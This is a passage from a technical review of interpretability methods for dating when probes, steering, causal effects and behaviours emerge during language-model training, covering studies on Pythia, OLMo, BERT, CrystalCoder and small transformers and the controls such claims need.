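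The study claims that reading came before control in 11 out of 11 cases. However, it counted only the cases, out of 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task, that it defined as following the standard order, so this result was nearly guaranteed. Its claim that the lag does not shrink in larger models is based on an interval from −0.72 to 0.44, which includes both a sizeable decrease and a sizeable increase.

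In a repeat on two sizes of OLMo 2, Xun reports the same general pattern with smaller effects. Under his rules, a result from fewer than three model sizes could be rated "weak" at most.

### Could the input alone explain the early probe score?

Xun's probes could still detect at step 143,000 everything they could detect at step 1,000, in models of both 160 million and 12 billion parameters. A property that is obvious from the prompt's wording, such as the presence of a certain word, would produce this result.

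The preprint reports no comparison with an untrained network, no probe on the raw input and no task with random labels. It also prints no sample prompt, so readers can't judge how obvious the difference is. The input alone could therefore explain the score, and running the probes at step 0 would have been an easy way to check.

### Does a failed push show that the information is unused?

At the final checkpoint, after 143,000 steps, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's outputs had an AUROC of 0.968, so information about the right answer was reaching the output by some route. Yet the effect of the push at that checkpoint had a z-score of −0.56. Since the test detected no effect in a model that demonstrably uses the information, a null result at an earlier checkpoint can't show that the model wasn't using it then.

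A probe can easily give the wrong direction for steering. For example, one activation might be +10 for positive items and −10 for negative ones, while another is +1 and −1, and later layers use only the second. A standard regularised probe gives more weight to large, clear differences, so its direction has ten times as much of the first activation as of the second. A push of length 1 along that direction moves the second activation by about 0.1, but positive and negative items differ by 2 in that activation. The push would therefore do very little, although removing the second activation would ruin the answers.

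The size of the push is another difficulty. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end. A push of length 1 was about 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 and less than half the typical size at the end, so the early harm could come from pushing much too far. Xun reports that stronger and weaker pushes made no difference where the main result was null, but he doesn't list the strengths he tried.

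He also divides the effect of the push by this typical size, gets less than 0.11 per cent in the three largest models, and concludes that the network relies less and less on the direction. But the ratio falls whenever the activations grow, even if the network responds to a given push the same way as before. If the response is proportional to the push, multiplying the effect by the typical size gives a better estimate of what the direction normally contributes. In the largest model at the end of training, that estimate is about 0.005 units of answer score. The direction does seem to matter very little there, but the ratio doesn't show that the network came to rely on it less.

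Noise limits which effects the study can detect in the larger models. The largest effect anywhere in the study was 0.016, while a typical random push changed the score by 0.029 at 6.9 billion parameters and by 0.033 at 12 billion. By Xun's own rule, effects that small are unresolved. The largest model's z-scores of −2.43 and 2.49 are therefore hard to explain unless the noise at those two checkpoints was far below its usual level.

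Xun defends the simple push as a direct test of the common assumption that a direction good for reading is also good for steering. His results are reasonable evidence against that assumption in these tasks. To learn whether the models use the information at all, he would need an intervention that should change the answer if they do, such as replacing the whole activation at that layer with one from an item with the opposite label. If that changed the answer and the push didn't, the push would have failed because the probe's direction was wrong for steering.

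### How little of an activation the output needs

A network can hold a lot of information that its output doesn't use. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations at a given layer into components and learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each. They penalised large weights, then put the reduced activation back into the network. They chose the weights to preserve different things, and did this at six layers and eight checkpoints in each of seven models, including three sizes of Pythia.

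| What the weights had to preserve | Share of total weight kept | Error in the activation | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 73.0 per cent | 0.215 | 0.37 |
| What a simple trained map could pass to the output layer | 83.4 per cent | 0.270 | 0.47 |
| The network's own output | 6.6 per cent | 0.959 | 0.80 |

Replacing every activation with the average one would give an error of 1. The weights in the last row therefore discarded nearly all the variation between activations, yet the network's predictions hardly changed. A probe trained on the full activation could use that discarded variation and score well. This makes Xun's null results less surprising, though the two studies used different tasks.

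Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that they give no onset dates. They used a single penalty throughout and set no threshold at which a reduced activation counts as good enough. A threshold might not help date onset, because in the Pythia models the reduced activations reproduced the output less faithfully as training went on. The correlation between checkpoint order and the size of the disturbance to the output was at least 0.83. In EuroBERT-210M, a multilingual model that fills in missing words, the trend was the opposite.

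A likely reason for the Pythia trend is that a model early in training predicts little beyond common words, and a few components can reproduce those predictions. On this measure, a checkpoint could look most complete before it can do anything useful. To find when a capability appears, researchers would have to measure how much of the activation the model needs to keep its right answers on a particular task, starting from the step at which it first gives them.

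### When anger becomes steerable

In *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) found an apparent onset for steering. They used checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, saved every 15,000 steps. At each checkpoint, they collected activations for pairs of short scenarios, one that would make someone angry and one that would prompt another emotion. They took the main direction in which the pairs differed and added it to the activations in the top ten layers while the model replied to a message. ChatGPT then rated the anger in the reply, on a scale where 10 was the level of anger in the steered reply of the fully fine-tuned final model.

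Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training, then its effect rose sharply. The model could already express anger when prompted to. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and responded more weakly.

For anger, the model showed the behaviour before steering could control it. The order was reversed in the image model that Park and colleagues studied, where edits produced small blue circles before ordinary prompts could. These results are compatible because the date when steering first works depends on the quality of the steering direction as well as on what the model can do.

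That is the main reason to doubt the 68 per cent figure. She and colleagues calculated a new direction at every checkpoint, and early in training the main direction explained hardly more of the variation than the next few. They describe the early directions as mostly noise. Adding noise to a model would not make its output angry, even if the model could already express anger well. Their explanation is that steering needs the emotion to be cleanly separated along one direction, and that this separation develops late. But a direction taken from a later checkpoint, or from better scenarios, might have worked at earlier checkpoints.

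The researchers also report no comparison with random directions. They used the same strength of push at every checkpoint, so its size relative to the activations could have changed, as it did in Xun's experiment. The paper gives that strength as 40 in one place and about 10 for this family of models in another. The researchers first fine-tuned every checkpoint on a small set of conversations because the unmodified models didn't give sensible replies, so the date applies to the checkpoints with that fine-tuning.

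In another test, they steered towards correct answers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Steering lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later. On two of the sets, it raised accuracy only at the final checkpoint. Xun's early steering also did harm. This may be because a poorly estimated direction is more likely to disturb a network than to help it. Only a control that steers in a random direction can distinguish this from a real early effect.

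### A harmful mechanism that comes first

The best evidence that different parts of a mechanism begin to matter at different times comes from a task on which models get worse before they get better. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the name that appears only once. They compared each model's scores for the two names, so random guessing would be right half the time.

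Early in training, the models came to prefer the repeated name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model was right only 31.7 per cent of the time, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. Accuracy also fell below chance in all nine additional runs the researchers checked, so the dip isn't specific to one seed.

They looked for heads whose output made the right name less likely, then tested those heads on names and sentence templates not used in the selection. Replacing each head's output with its average on sentences without a repeated name moved the model's preference towards the right name at all three main model sizes. When they changed the first appearance of the name that these heads could draw on, the heads' contribution followed the new name, so the heads were copying.

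In the finished models, another head counteracts the copying by lowering the repeated name's score. Dahiya and Blondin found the most important head of this kind at the end of training, then traced it back through earlier checkpoints.

| | 160 million | 410 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with the lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Right name's score minus repeated name's score at that step | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
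| Change when the copying heads' outputs are replaced | +0.804 | +0.285 | +0.381 |
| Suppressing head's attention to the repeated name at that step | 0.9 per cent | 6.2 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| The same at the end of training | 93.4 per cent | 33.6 per cent | 52.7 per cent |

In the smallest model, the suppressing head's attention to the repeated name jumped to 84.9 per cent between steps 2,000 and 3,000, just as accuracy began to recover. So the suppressing head became active during that interval, whereas the copying heads already affected the output at step 2,000. For Pythia, the suppressing head's date is based on its attention and the direction of its output. In two GPT-2 runs, the researchers also replaced the future suppressing head. This had almost no effect at step 1,500, but at the end of training it lowered the right name's relative score by 1.9 in one run and 1.5 in the other.

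They then copied the suppressing head's final weights into the same head at the low point and left everything else unchanged. This closed 35, 68 and 41 per cent of the gap between the low point and the finished model, in order of model size, and raised accuracy to between 69 and 89 per cent. Because the transplanted head received the early model's own activations, those activations must already have contained much of the information it used. The early model was mainly missing a head that could use that information.

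A further experiment shows why random controls matter. The researchers replaced the activations at the second "John" with those from a sentence that had a third name there. In the smallest model at step 2,000, this raised the correct name's relative score by 0.953. Replacing them with random numbers of the same overall size raised it by 0.920, so nearly all of the benefit came from destroying the original activations rather than from the new name.

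At the end of training, both replacements *lowered* the score by about 4.1. Defining causal onset as the first checkpoint at which an ablation does damage would miss the early period, when the same activations were already affecting the output in the wrong direction. The effect also passes through zero somewhere between +0.95 and −4.1, so a checkpoint saved near that point would give a null result even though the component was active. Causal onset should therefore count reliable effects of either sign, and an isolated null between two strong effects doesn't mean that the component stopped affecting the output.

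The full account applies to one task in three fairly small models. The researchers found related reversals in larger Pythia models, GPT-2 and an older OLMo model, but they don't claim that the same heads or mechanisms are responsible. They also don't know why copying comes first.

### Copying, withholding and retrieval in OLMo 2

Gao and Gao also looked at the order in which the parts of their labelling mechanism develop, using six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and five of the 7-billion-parameter one. They tested three abilities:

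- Copying means outputting a label that has already appeared more than once in the prompt.
- Withholding means not outputting any of the labels when none has appeared twice.
- Retrieval means favouring the label that goes with the right kind of sentence, even when each label has appeared only once.

| | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | By 21 billion tokens | By 42 billion tokens |
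| Withholding | Between 315 and 839 billion tokens | By 42 billion tokens |
| Retrieval | Not by 4 trillion tokens | By 630 billion tokens |

Gao and Gao conclude that the parts appear in the order copying, withholding, retrieval. This order combines evidence from two models, because neither shows all three steps separately. In the smaller model, withholding clearly came after copying, but retrieval never appeared. In the larger one, retrieval came last, but copying and withholding were both present at the first checkpoint and could have developed in either order.

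Each measurement used only 30 prompts. When retrieval appeared in the larger model, its accuracy was 67 per cent. If that means the model chose correctly between two labels on 20 of 30 prompts, guessing would do at least as well about 5 per cent of the time. The change in withholding is much clearer. At its first three checkpoints, the smaller model gave a label on 60 to 73 per cent of the prompts where it should have withheld one, and this fell to 3 to 17 per cent at its last three.

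Most of these dates are behavioural, but copying also has a causal test. Ablating 16 heads that detect repeated tokens removed the preference for the repeated label from the first checkpoint onwards. In the 1-billion-parameter model at 21 billion tokens, the margin fell from 0.11 to −1.96. The same heads affected withholding less consistently. Ablating them made the finished 1-billion-parameter model and the early 7-billion-parameter model more likely to give a label when they should have withheld one, but made the finished 7-billion-parameter model less likely to do so.

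According to Gao and Gao, the parts have to develop in this order because of how they depend on each other. That is plausible for copying and withholding, since a model has no need to withhold a label before it tends to copy one. It is less convincing for withholding and retrieval. When Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, the signal that switches retrieval on and off developed only if they penalised retrieval at the wrong times. Retrieval can evidently develop without that signal, so it may appear late in OLMo 2 just because it is harder to learn.

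### When the heads change but the algorithm stays

In several of these experiments, researchers choose a head from the finished model and follow it back through training. This works only if the same head did the job throughout. According to Dahiya and Blondin's summary of *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), the individual heads that fill particular roles can change during training even while the roles and the model's broad algorithm stay the same.

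The date when a particular head takes on a role is therefore distinct from the date when the role first appears in the model. Suppose one head starts to suppress repeated names at step 5,000 and another gradually takes over between steps 30,000 and 40,000. Tracing the finished model's head back through the checkpoints would date suppression to about step 30,000, which is 25,000 steps after it first appeared. The model's behaviour might not change at all during the handover, and ablating either head alone in that period might have little effect because the other can compensate.

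Searching for the responsible heads afresh at every checkpoint avoids this, but it can pick out heads that aren't responsible. One of the 144 heads in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model will always have the largest effect, even at a checkpoint where none does the job. Researchers therefore have to confirm each choice on new prompts and against random heads from the same layers, as Gao and Gao did for their finished models. Even then, a role spread thinly over dozens of heads will show up only when researchers ablate those heads together.

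A date for a particular head still helps explain how that head developed, but it can't show when the model first performed the role, and it doesn't apply to other runs. The two GPT-2 models that Dahiya and Blondin studied developed different suppressing heads. In both, though, repeating a name was already harming the answer at step 1,500, when the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect.

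## Changing training to test whether one event depends on another

Ablation, patching and steering act on a checkpoint after the training that produced it. They can show that the checkpoint's output depends on a component, but not that the network needed that component to learn.

A finished network may fail without a component that it never needed for learning. Chen and colleagues describe how this could happen. A structure forms early, later parts of the network develop ways to cancel its output, and removing it then leaves those parts with nothing to cancel. A network may also need a component early in training but not afterwards. They cite research in which image networks needed neurons specialised in a single class of image only early in training. Researchers who removed such neurons from the finished network might wrongly conclude that they had never mattered.

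A training-time intervention changes a structure while the network is learning, by suppressing it or by supplying it early. Researchers then compare the result with an ordinary run. Such comparisons can support three different conclusions:

- The structure is necessary on this route. When researchers suppress it, the capability comes later, comes out weaker or doesn't come at all. The network might still learn the capability some other way.
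- Supplying the structure is sufficient to speed learning. The capability comes sooner when the network doesn't have to develop the structure for itself.
- The structure is the bottleneck. Supplying it removes most of the delay, and supplying other parts of the mechanism doesn't.

A structure can be necessary without being the bottleneck. Every car needs wheels, but a factory that is waiting for engines won't finish its cars any sooner if the wheels arrive early.

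### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

In the sentence "The dog chased a small cat", "small" modifies "cat", so grammarians call "cat" the parent of "small". They call "chased" the parent of "cat". Some attention heads in trained BERT models specialise in one relation of this kind, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

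To score it, they take each head's predicted parent for a word to be the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it. For each type of relation, they use the most accurate head. The score is the share of words whose parents these heads predict correctly, measured on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. A high score doesn't prove that a head has learned grammar. Adjectives usually come just before their nouns, so a head that always attended to the next word would correctly predict the parents of most adjectives.

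In ordinary runs, this score jumped at the start of BERT's steep fall in loss, before the break in BLiMP accuracy. To test whether the second event depended on the first, the researchers trained more models with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_prediction + λ · Σ γ(i, j).

The sum covers every pair of words i and j in which one is the parent of the other. For each pair, γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight from i to j across all heads and layers, plus the largest from j to i. Training suppresses this attention when λ is positive and encourages it when λ is negative.

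The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs of each kind. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on these tasks before testing it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
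| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither the attention score nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear break, and BLiMP accuracy ended 7 points lower. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong, because the suppressed models still scored 17 points above the 0.50 expected from guessing, compared with 24 for the ordinary models. The researchers themselves say that the models eventually find other ways to represent some of these abilities. Syntactic attention seems necessary for the abrupt rise in accuracy and for about 30 per cent of the total gain.

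When the researchers changed the step at which syntactic attention began, the BLiMP onset still came after it. If the two events had been independent and their order only a coincidence of timing, delaying the first should sometimes have reversed that order.

### Could the penalty have harmed grammar by another route?

The rewarded models are evidence against the possibility that the penalty lowered BLiMP accuracy simply by making BERT a worse language model in general. Their loss and GLUE scores were much worse than those of the suppressed models, yet their BLiMP accuracy stayed at 0.74. Poor general quality was therefore not enough to lower BLiMP accuracy, unless the extra syntactic attention made up for the damage.

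An effect of distance is harder to rule out. Grammatically related words are often close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues found that the suppressed models concentrated less on the nearest words and seemed to rely more on distant context. Some BLiMP items depend on words only a few positions apart, such as "patients" and "themselves" in "These patients do respect themselves". A model that attended too little to nearby words could fail these items even if grammatical relations had no special role in its learning. A good control would penalise attention between grammatically unrelated words at the same distances. If BLiMP accuracy fell just as far, distance would explain the original result, not syntax.

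The researchers accept that their penalty may have affected something closely associated with syntactic attention instead of the structure itself. They expect this problem to be small because the penalty targets specific pairs of words.

Constant suppression also makes a low test score ambiguous. The penalty shaped these models' weights right up to the test, so they may never have learned some of the grammar, or they may have learned it but been unable to apply it without syntactic attention. Lifting the penalty partway through training helps to separate these explanations, because the models can then develop syntactic attention before the test.

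### Brief suppression

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps, the models went on to develop it sooner and more strongly than ordinary models. Their loss at step 100,000 was slightly better, at 1.75 against 1.77, but their GLUE and BLiMP scores were not significantly different. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, which probably exaggerates the improvement in loss. With longer training, that improvement was no longer significant.

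They suggest that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which draws on more distant words. When syntactic attention is suppressed, the loss has an early break at about step 6,000, which they interpret as the onset of the other strategy. Lifting the penalty during this transition produced the worst models on every measure. Lifting it afterwards was less harmful, although those models never showed the usual jump in syntactic attention. This is another reason to limit the claim of necessity to the way BERT ordinarily learns.

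### Why finished models showed no correlation

Across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, the attention score predicted neither BLiMP accuracy nor loss. This is compatible with the result of the suppression experiment, because the finished models had probably all developed syntactic attention, and once a model has enough of it, having more may not help. The rewarded models fit this explanation. Their BLiMP onset came before their syntactic attention had stopped rising, and their final accuracy was no better than that of ordinary models.

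Comparing models that all have a structure can't show what would happen without it. Even a strong correlation between syntactic attention and grammar wouldn't have shown that one depends on the other, because favourable starting weights could improve both.

### Supplying attention early

Side effects could always explain the results of suppression, because many changes make a network worse. They are less likely to explain an intervention that makes a network learn faster. Olsson and colleagues provided an early example by building smeared keys into their small transformers. Later experiments supply the attention pattern itself.

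Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The test sentences used new wording, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising whole sentences. The model first learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then levelled off at the lowest value possible without using facts about individuals, and it began to learn those facts only later.

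During this plateau, the model attended more and more to the person's name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this mattered, the researchers saved checkpoints from one run and then trained a new model from scratch. Throughout the new run, they replaced the model's attention patterns with those that one saved checkpoint produced on the same text. The new model still had to learn everything else.

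Attention patterns from later in the plateau made the model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed it. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those from before any learning. At those steps, attention went mainly to words that indicated the type of attribute and little to the name, so whether trained attention helps depends on which words it goes to.

Zucchet and colleagues explain the effect by how errors travel back through a network. When the model predicts the wrong birthplace, the correction reaches earlier tokens in proportion to the attention they received. If the name gets 1 per cent of the attention instead of 50 per cent, the correction reaching it along this path is 50 times weaker, so the layers that store facts about that person learn slowly.

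They also consider a statistical explanation: a model may have to encounter the same person several times before it has evidence that the attributes belong to that person. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people, which supports this. But it can't be the whole explanation, because supplying the attention patterns removed the plateau without making each person appear more often. However, the supplied patterns came from a model already trained on the same people, so they might have carried some information about individuals. Using patterns from a model trained on different people would rule this out.

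Changing only the data, so that some people appeared much more often than others, also shortened the plateau. This is what we would expect if attention learned on common names also works for rare ones. However, the model then learned about the rarer people more slowly. Adjusting the balance during training gave better results than any fixed balance.

### Moving the date in both directions

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, used a much simpler task, for which they knew the ideal attention pattern. A one-layer transformer received 16 numbers. It had to repeat the first number, then add each neighbouring pair and give the remainder after dividing by 17. For example, 3, 5, 14 should produce 3, 8, 2.

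Their progress measure was the share of attention, by absolute size, that went to the positions needed for each answer. It rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. They then trained the network with the attention to those positions multiplied by a constant from the start. Multiplying by 10 made the network learn sooner, and multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made it learn later. Because changing the attention changed when the network learned, the progress in attention was more than a side effect of learning.

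The largest effect comes from the artificial bit task of Baherwani and colleagues. In a harder version, each of the 16 output bits depended on eight input bits. An ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores for the right bits, the model converged in under 1,000 steps. They found the same contrast with a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. With 512 cells, ordinary models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers supplied the attention, the plateau lasted about 100 steps, regardless of the number of cells.

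These results call for caution because the researchers gave the network much of the answer. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16, and the raised scores marked the right choice for every output. The experiment shows that supplying attention is enough to speed learning when most of the difficulty is in finding the right positions. Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern for researchers to supply.

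For Pythia, Baherwani and colleagues therefore intervened on checkpoints, inserting the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints in the probability of the right answer, so the rest of the earlier network could already use those patterns. However, the researchers had selected the heads with the largest effect on the same prompt, which favours a positive result. Most Pythia checkpoints are also only 1,000 steps apart, so the rest of the network might have become able to use the patterns only shortly before the model could do the task. Showing that attention had delayed the ability would require supplying the patterns during training.

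### When is one part the bottleneck?

To show that attention is the bottleneck, researchers must also show that supplying other parts of the mechanism helps much less. Gopalani and Hu made this comparison by fixing some of a new network's weights at the final values from a trained network and training the rest from random starting values. The plateau disappeared when they fixed both the embeddings and the weights that determine attention, but remained when they fixed only the feed-forward layer or only the embeddings.

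The result for the feed-forward layer is less convincing than it looks. A trained feed-forward layer works on activations in a particular format, which a network with new random embeddings doesn't initially produce. The fixed layer may have failed to help only because it didn't fit the rest of the network.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* demonstrates this problem. In one test, the second layer learned much faster with a first layer trained from the same starting weights than with one from a different run, although both first layers worked well. The experimenters therefore clamped activations instead of weights. On every training example, they set part of the network's computation to its ideal result and let the rest learn.

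Their two-layer transformer saw two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character from the same class as one of the first two. It had to give the matching label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the network couldn't memorise them. At first it learned only to guess between the two labels present, and after a plateau its accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. The table shows what happened when the experimenters supplied different parts of the induction mechanism from the start, in a network with only one active second-layer head.

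| Part supplied | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| That attention and the information it copies forward | A sharper fall, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Everything needed to find the right label | A smooth fall with no plateau |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |

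Attention to the previous token is a common sign that an induction head is forming, and Howe used it to forecast the onset of induction quite accurately. Yet supplying that pattern alone made little difference in this network, which suggests that an event can predict a capability well without being what delays it.

The experimenters conclude that the date depends on three interacting parts: the first layer, the matching of the current character to the earlier one, and the copying of the label. They illustrate this with a simple model of learning. If single numbers replace their vectors, the network has to make the product abc equal 1, and its loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training increases a at a rate of (1 − abc)·bc. This rate is about 0.01 if all three numbers start at 0.1, about 0.1 if c is already 1, and 0.9 if b and c are both 1. Each part is learned slowly while the others are weak, so supplying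 any one of them speeds up the rest.

The part that causes most of the delay also depends on the data. The network took longer to learn matching, but not copying, when there were more classes of character, and longer to learn copying, but not matching, when there were more possible labels. Both changes delayed the full mechanism. A claim that one part is the bottleneck therefore applies to a particular dataset and network.

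### What learning can do without

Training-time interventions can also show that a structure is unnecessary. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, the full network developed induction behaviour in all eight of its second-layer heads. After training, removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. These ablations show that the heads can compensate for one another, but not whether the network needed several of them to learn. Other networks were trained with only one second-layer head active from the start. All of them learned the task, though later than the full network, so the extra heads sped up learning but were not necessary for it.

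Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reduced the mechanism much further in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer that reads a list of items and labels and has to give the label of one item. They proved that if all the weights start at zero and the data favour no particular direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the model, so it effectively has 19 parameters.

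By the end of ordinary training, three of the 19 stood out. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the right label, and the third passes that label to the output. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero and trained only these three, an induction head still formed, slightly sooner than in ordinary training. This model can therefore learn without the other 16. Ordinary transformers may need more than these three, because they start from random weights and their residual stream mixes information that this model keeps separate.

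With only three parameters to follow, Muşat and colleagues could also prove the order in which they emerge, under some further assumptions about the data. The output comes first, then the second layer's attention, then the first layer's, which is the order Bietti and colleagues observed. With N pairs of items and labels in the context, the first stage takes time proportional to N and the whole process takes time proportional to N², so doubling a long context roughly quadruples the total time.

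The delay comes from diluted learning signals. As in the model of Bietti and colleagues, the output can start learning while attention is still spread evenly, even though the right label makes up only about 1/N of what it receives. The second layer finds the right label using what the first layer retrieves, which is also diluted, so the second layer's learning signal is only about 1/N². Once the second layer works, the first layer gets a strong signal and learns quickly.

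So the part that forms last can delay the part before it. By this reasoning, supplying the first layer's attention pattern should help most when the context is long. The clamping experiment used only two pairs, which may be partly why supplying that pattern alone did so little.

In some tasks, attention may develop at the same time as the rest of the mechanism rather than ahead of it. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained small transformers on sequences in which each token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more strongly than others. At first, every head attended mainly to the most important group. Later, different heads specialised in different groups. At each stage, the network's predictions were close to those of a model that could see only the groups learned so far. The researchers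 conclude that the network learned where to attend and how to use the information together, although similar predictions can't rule out a short lag between the two.

Yüksel and colleagues also trained a simplified version of the network whose heads all started out identical. It learned to use the most important group and then made no further progress. Identical heads receive identical updates, so these heads could never specialise. In this network, some initial difference between the heads is necessary for learning the other two groups.

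## What each order of events supports

Most studies compare dates from ordinary runs and don't change training to test whether one event depends on another. The order of the dates alone supports only a modest claim. For five common orders, the table lists the claim each one supports and the alternative explanations for any stronger claim.

| Order | Claim it supports | Rival explanations for a larger claim | Check |
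|---|---|---|---|
| Probe before behaviour | The information was readable before the model passed the output test | The probe is more sensitive; the probe learned the task itself; an untrained network carries the information too | Score the probe and the output on the same items and options; run the probe on the raw input and on an untrained network |
| Pattern before behaviour | A head attended in this way before the model passed the output test | One cause produced both; the pattern serves another task | Delay or supply the pattern during training |
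| Causal effect before behaviour | The output already depended on this component | The component belonged to a different, earlier method; the edit does general damage | Compare the direction of the effect early and late; make random edits of the same size |
| Behaviour before probe or steering | The model passed the test before this probe or edit worked | The probe or edit is too weak; the model first used a shortcut | Try other probes and edits; test items on which the shortcut fails |
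| All together | The events fall in the same gap between checkpoints | One cause produced them all; the checkpoints are too sparse to show the order | Save more checkpoints; move one event and watch the others |

### A probe that works before training starts

One of the widest gaps between a probe and behaviour comes from Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model nine numbered sentences. While the model processed one of them, they added a vector to its activations at every word, leaving the text unchanged. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered, and took the digit from one to nine that it scored highest as its answer. They also used a probe to identify the sentence from the model's activations at the end of the same prompts. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

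| | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3 per cent | 11.1 per cent |
| Released base model | 99.1 per cent | 89.6 per cent |

The probe was already right 37.2 per cent of the time before any training, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels, so its early success isn't enough to show that the early model had detected the change but couldn't yet report it. Probe onset comes at step 0, when the model has learned nothing, if it means beating shuffled labels, and somewhere in the first 8.4 billion tokens if it means clearly beating the untrained network.

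The information was present at step 0 because the researchers had added it, and even random weights carry traces of a large disturbance to later tokens. In other untrained networks, Rubin and colleagues added a vector eight times the typical size of the activations and left out the question. A probe on the activations 256 tokens after the list still identified the correct sentence 21.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent when they added no vector.

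The behavioural date also depends on the setting. The released model answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time when the vector went in at layer 0, but only 37.7 per cent at layer 6. With a 50 per cent threshold, the model counts as having the ability only in the first setting. The researchers chose layer 0 after looking at a range of settings, because the released model answered best there.

### A more sensitive measure gives an earlier date

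Two measures can follow the same change and still give different dates. Suppose a probe's score and a behavioural score both rise by 1 point every 100 steps from step 0. If the probe test has enough items to detect a rise of 2 points, but the behavioural test can detect only a rise of 20 points, the measured onsets are step 200 for the probe and step 2,000 for behaviour. The lag of 1,800 steps comes entirely from the difference in the tests' sensitivity.

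Labelled examples can give a probe a similar advantage. The probe for OLMo 3 learned from 288 labelled trials each time the researchers fitted it, while the model had to answer without any labelled examples. Putting solved examples in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on the same 288 trials would make the comparison fairer, although fine-tuning might teach the model the task.

The number of measurements can also affect the date given to an onset. Lam-Muir had registered a rule for describing the shape of learning curves, and under that rule his model's accuracy on four-relation questions counted as a gradual climb. But accuracy was zero in 71.3 per cent of 1,643 measurements and never exceeded 3 out of 40. The rule relied on the highest score, so one lucky measurement was enough to keep the curve from being classed as flat. He reported the label but rejected it. Dating an onset by the first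 score above a low threshold has the same weakness, since a measure taken 1,643 times has many more chances to pass early by luck than one taken eight times.

Some output tests are more sensitive than others. When the 160-million-parameter Pythia model was at its worst on the two-name task, it gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4 per cent and the right name 1.2 per cent. On average, the two names ranked about 15th and 29th among all possible next tokens. Dahiya and Blondin found a clear preference for the wrong name because they compared only the two names. A test that counted only the model's first choice would usually have recorded neither name.

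Agreement between different methods is evidence against this explanation. In Park and colleagues' image model, edited activations and exaggerated prompts began to produce small blue circles at about the same step. Classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture, also became effective only after that point. If the model's control of colour and size had improved gradually and the methods differed only in strength, the strongest should have worked much earlier than the others.

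### A probe can learn to add

Controls for what a probe can learn by itself matter most when the task is easy for that kind of probe. Suppose a network's activations contain two numbers, *a* in one place and *b* in another. A linear probe can give each a weight of 1 and output *a* + *b*. It will be right even on sums it has never seen, although the network hasn't added the numbers.

When the probe itself has learned to add, training the same kind of probe on the raw input would reveal this, because it would do just as well there. Testing the original probe on new sums would not, because it can add those too.

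A linear probe can't do some tasks by itself. For example, it can't work out from two separate bits whether exactly one of them is a 1, because no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the probe succeeds on all four cases, the network must have combined the bits non-linearly. But random weights can do that too, so the untrained control is still necessary. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders and saliency maps (which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output) can also produce plausible interpretations of an untrained network.

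### An early effect can belong to a different method

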